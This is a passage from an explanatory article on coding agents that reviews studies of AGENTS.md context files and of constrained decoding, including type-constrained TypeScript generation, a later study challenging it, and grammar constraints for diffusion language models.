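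Khatri's most useful evidence is about why agents failed. In one OpShin task, the agent built the whole required compiler optimisation but introduced a bug that no fact in a context file would have prevented. But the file did seem to change how Claude worked. OpShin's AGENTS.md warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its instructions, Claude ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. This result comes from only a handful of tasks and isn't statistically significant, but it suggests that one well-chosen warning could save time even when a longer file adds cost.

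Khatri suggests that two earlier studies had conflicting results because one used Codex and the other used Claude. That can't be the full explanation, since Gloaguen and colleagues tested both.

Passing tests is also an imperfect measure of success. *UTBoost* (2025) found that 23 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks had insufficient tests, so a wrong patch could pass. Mark Müller and Veselin Raychev, who wrote the AGENTS.md study with three others, worked at the code-agent company LogicStar.ai. The study's results went against the advice of the large agent makers, and others can check them using the published data.

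The tasks in the AGENTS.md study and in Khatri's all come from Python projects. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that models are trained on a lot of Python and may already have learned its usual tools and conventions. A context file could help more with a rare programming language, which appears less in training data. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in the AGENTS.md study.

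## Making models generate valid code

Mündler has also worked on constrained decoding, which blocks certain errors while a model generates code, whereas tests can reveal a faulty program only after it is written.

After the model scores the possible next tokens, a checker removes those that would make a valid program impossible, and the model picks from the rest. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the checker removes the first, the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25. The chosen token is added to the text and the process repeats. The model may stop only when the text is a complete, valid program.

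The usual alternative to constrained decoding is to let the model finish, run a compiler and return any error messages for another attempt. This works with any model and needs no special checker, but the model has to use the messages to correct the code, which may take several rounds. Constrained decoding aims for valid code in a single pass.

The checker has to test whether the text so far, *s*, can still become a valid program. If *L* is the set of valid programs, this means testing whether some ending *s′* exists such that *s* followed by *s′* is in *L*. An ordinary compiler can't do this, because it only tests whether *s* itself is in *L* and would reject almost any half-written program.

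### Checking types during generation

Earlier checkers for general-purpose languages mostly enforced syntax, such as matching brackets. Mündler, Jingxuan He and colleagues (2025) found that syntax caused only 6% of the compile errors in the TypeScript code they generated, and failed type checks caused the other 94%. They therefore built a checker that also enforces the type system, so that finished code is well-typed. Mündler and He led the project, working with Hao Wang, Koushik Sen, Dawn Song and Martin Vechev. Their paper, *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, appeared at PLDI 2025, a programming-languages conference.

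Types are harder to check in unfinished code. Suppose *s* is a string and the model has written `let n: number = s`. A compiler would report an error because the program puts a string where a number belongs. But the model can still make the code valid by adding `.length`, since the length of a string is a number. The checker should therefore block a semicolon at this point and allow a full stop. The letter *s* could also be the start of a longer name, such as a number variable called `sum`.

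To decide such cases, the checker first lists the types the unfinished expression could already have. It then searches for a path from one of these to the required type, where each step extends the expression with an operator, a function call or a member such as `.length`. For example, adding `.length` to a string gives a number. Where a number is required, the model could even write `.toUpperCase`, which is a function, because it could then call the function to get a string and take that string's length.

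Some search paths never end because, in TypeScript, `valueOf` returns the value it belongs to, so repeatedly applying it to functions produces ever more deeply nested function types. Mündler and colleagues stop the search when types become more complex without leading to anything new. The checker may therefore reject some unusual but valid code.

The search is part of a prefix automaton, which moves between states as it reads characters. Each state records which part of the program is being written, which variables exist, and what type the current expression must have. In a prefix automaton, every reachable state has a path to a valid ending, so the checker only has to test whether the automaton still has a state to move to after reading the proposed token. After `let n: number = s`, it can read a full stop but not a semicolon.

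The main theoretical result is soundness, which means that any program a model finishes under these constraints is well-typed. Mündler and colleagues proved this for a small core language. For their TypeScript version, they relied instead on about 400 unit tests and comparisons with the official compiler.

Soundness doesn't guarantee that the model will finish the program. In one test, CodeLlama 34B tried to use `.sort` on a number, which has no such member. The checker steered the model to `.toString`, and the model then added one operation after another without finishing.

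Soundness also doesn't guarantee that the program is correct. DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a function to find a number's largest divisor, but left out what to return if the loop found none. The type checker required the function to return a number in that case, so the model added `return 1`, though any other number would also have passed the check.

### The TypeScript results and a later challenge

The experiments used six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters: three sizes of Gemma 2, DeepSeek Coder 33B, CodeLlama 34B and Qwen2.5 32B. The models did three tasks based on short programming problems from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks. In synthesis, they wrote a function from a description. In translation, they converted a Python function to TypeScript. In repair, they used the compiler's error message to try to fix a program that hadn't compiled.

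In synthesis, the constraints cut compile errors by an average of 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. Perfect syntax checking would have cut them by only 9.0% and 4.9%. Functional correctness rose much less, with relative increases of 3.5% in synthesis (about two percentage points) and 5.0% in translation. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, went from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval in synthesis. In repair, where the models started from a much lower success rate, the relative increase was 37.0%.

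The gains in synthesis were small partly because most programs compiled without constraints. Only 292 of the 3,816 unconstrained attempts at HumanEval problems, about 8%, failed to compile. Making a program compile also didn't always make it correct. With constraints, 26 more of Gemma 2 27B's synthesis programs compiled, and 17 of them passed their tests.

Mündler and colleagues report that running time increased by an average of 39.1% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP, although their figures for individual models on HumanEval average 34%. They limited the slowdown by drawing one token and checking only that token, then drawing again if it failed. With Gemma 2 2B, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time. When they instead checked the whole vocabulary at each step, every problem exceeded the five-minute limit.

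The method also needs the model's next-token probabilities, which commercial services did not provide in full. ChatProtect had needed only the generated text. Model providers could build the checker into their own systems, as some had already done with checkers for JSON, a common data format.

The checker also covers only part of TypeScript. It doesn't support user-defined classes, functions used before their definition, or most imports. To imitate a checker for the whole language, Mündler and colleagues applied the constraints only when an unconstrained program failed to compile. This gave the constrained method a second attempt that the unconstrained method didn't get, so part of the improvement may come from trying again.

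*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) applied the same type constraints to every program, using the same six models, three levels of randomness and ten runs per setting. The models solved significantly more problems without constraints in 22 of 24 settings, and the other two showed no significant difference. At the lowest level of randomness, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the HumanEval problems without constraints and 72.3% with them.

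The unsupported features explain much of the loss. Without constraints, Gemma 2 2B had written 4,231 programs that compiled, but the checker would have rejected 982 (23%) of them. In one problem, a model began to call a helper function, `isPalindrome`, that it would normally have defined further down. The checker blocked the name, so the model used `isNaN`, an existing function that checks whether a value is not a number. The resulting program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

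The two studies are compatible because they used the checker differently. With a checker this incomplete, it makes sense to compile the program first and use constraints only if compilation fails.

Constrained decoding can distort what a model writes even when the checker is complete. Suppose a model chooses token A with probability 0.6 and token B with probability 0.4, and only 1% of its continuations after A are valid, while all of those after B are. Without constraints, about 1.5% of the model's valid programs would start with A, since 0.006/(0.006 + 0.4) ≈ 0.015. Constrained decoding still picks A 60% of the time, because A has at least one valid continuation, and it can then force the model into code it would rarely have written.

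Biagiola and colleagues also tested a complete syntax checker for TOML, a simple format for configuration files. The checker helped small models most. The share of files that exactly matched the reference answer rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma 2 2B, but only from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen2.5 32B. It stayed at 62.5% for Qwen3-Coder-Next, a newer model with 80 billion parameters, because that model made almost no syntax errors even without the checker. When the researchers changed the checker to forbid the optional space before an equals sign, Qwen3-Coder-Next's score fell to 1.9%. The space doesn't affect a file's meaning, but the model had such a strong tendency to write it that it usually failed to finish.

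Biagiola and colleagues also trained two of the models to write code that the TypeScript checker accepts. This raised Qwen2.5 32B's constrained score on HumanEval from 72.3% to 77.6%, but the trained model scored 82.0% without constraints.

### Text with gaps

A model that writes from left to right adds text only at the end. A diffusion language model starts with many empty positions and can fill them in any order, so its unfinished text may have several gaps, as in `int □() { □ 2; }`, where each square is a gap. A left-to-right checker can assess the text before the first gap, but not whether that text will fit with what comes later.

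*DINGO* (Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) constrains the output of diffusion models with regular expressions. These describe simple patterns but can't require brackets to match at any depth, as programming languages do. A context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules that defines which strings are valid, can express this requirement. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025), presented at ICLR 2026, introduced the first method that enforces such grammars on diffusion models.

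For example, a small language of matching round and square brackets has a grammar with one symbol, *S*, which can become nothing, (*S*)*S* or [*S*]*S*. A model has four positions to fill with one bracket each and has so far written `( _ _ ]`, which can still be completed as `()[]`. If the model proposes a round opening bracket for the third position, the text becomes `( _ ( ]`. The checker rejects this proposal because the text would end in `(]` whatever bracket filled the remaining gap. If the model proposes a square opening bracket instead, the checker accepts it because a round closing bracket in the gap would complete the text.

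The checker reaches these answers by comparing two sets of strings. One contains every text that filling the gaps could produce, valid or not, and a simple automaton can describe it. The other contains every string the grammar allows. If the two sets share a string, the gaps can still be filled to produce a valid text.

Both sets are usually infinite, so the checker can't compare them string by string. A standard construction combines the automaton and the grammar into a new grammar for the strings they share. For each symbol *A* in the original grammar and each pair of automaton states *p* and *q*, it creates a new symbol for the strings that *A* can produce and that take the automaton from *p* to *q*. A rule that turns *A* into *B* followed by *C* needs a separate version for every choice of first, middle and last state, so a 100-state automaton could turn one rule into a million.

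Mündler and colleagues avoid building most of this grammar. Their search starts with symbols that directly produce characters or nothing, then works upwards through the rules to find other symbols that can produce complete text. It stops when it reaches the start symbol, which proves that a shared string exists. In their conference slides, *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026), they report that their optimisations reduce the grammar's size by more than 99%.

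The checker assumes that each gap can hold text of any length, although a diffusion model has a fixed number of positions. In the bracket example, it would accept `( ( _ ]` because `))[` would complete it, but the gap has room for only one bracket. Tracking the exact space would make the check too slow. When the model gets stuck, the method can take a valid completion from the combined grammar, but it chooses that completion without using the model's probabilities.

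The experiments covered four diffusion models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three output formats:

- **C++:** An average of 26% of programs had valid syntax without constraints and 42% with them. Automatic completion raised this to more than 99%, but the share that passed their tests rose only from about 7% to 9%.
- **JSON:** Constraints increased the share of valid outputs by 14.7 percentage points, and automatic completion made all of them valid. The model Dream 7B gained most in correctness, from 7.4% to 14.3%.
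- **SMILES, a text notation for molecules:** Valid outputs rose from 67% to 93%, and to more than 99% with automatic completion. Only about 1.5% had described the right molecule without constraints, and this improved by just 0.2 points.

The C++ validity figures are based on a grammar that covers only part of the language and doesn't check types. The SMILES result shows most clearly that valid syntax is weak evidence of correctness.

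The gains from constraints also depend on how many positions the model fills at once. In the main experiments, it filled 256 positions in 32 steps, or eight at a time. When Dream 7B filled one position at a time, 98.2% of its C++ programs were valid without constraints, and 34.1% passed their tests. Constraints with automatic completion raised the pass rate only to 34.8%, since there were few invalid programs left to correct. Slower generation improved this model's code far more than constraints did.

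Constraints increased the median time to complete an output by 30%. The slides compare this favourably with generating the output twice, although DreamCoder 7B took 190% longer on C++. Mündler and colleagues also tested the method on ordinary models that fill gaps in existing code. Constraints increased the median time per token for these models by 125%. When the code had three gaps, DeepSeek Coder 33B's share of valid C++ programs rose from 36.4% to 93.5%, but its share of correct programs rose only from 12.6% to 15.4%.

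*Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026), which presents a later method for the same problem, describes this approach as rejection sampling, because the model proposes a token and the checker accepts or rejects it.

### When the model can run a compiler

Code agents may need constraints less, because they can run a compiler and correct the errors it reports. But constraints still reduced compilation failures in the TypeScript study's repair task, where models were shown the compiler's errors. Each model received the 292 HumanEval programs that had failed to compile, along with the error messages, and had one chance to rewrite each program. Without constraints, 194 of Gemma 2 2B's rewrites still didn't compile, compared with 103 with constraints. For Qwen2.5 32B, the numbers were 36 and 13.

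Constraints can therefore improve on a single round of compiler feedback. But an agent can compile its code repeatedly, and Qwen2.5 32B fixed 256 of the 292 compile errors in one unconstrained attempt. A few more rounds might have fixed many of the rest. The experiment didn't test this, or compare the computation needed for extra rounds with that needed to check each token.

Mündler and colleagues expected constraints to remain useful for harder problems and less common languages. They cited an evaluation in which Rust code from OpenAI's o1-mini and DeepSeek R1 failed to compile in 18% and 39% of cases, respectively. For OCaml and Haskell, which appear less often in training data, the models' error rates were between 40% and 60%. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current agents would need constraints.

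Mündler-Sasahara's later method in *Generative Compilation* brings constraints and feedback closer together, because the compiler's feedback arrives while the model is still writing.
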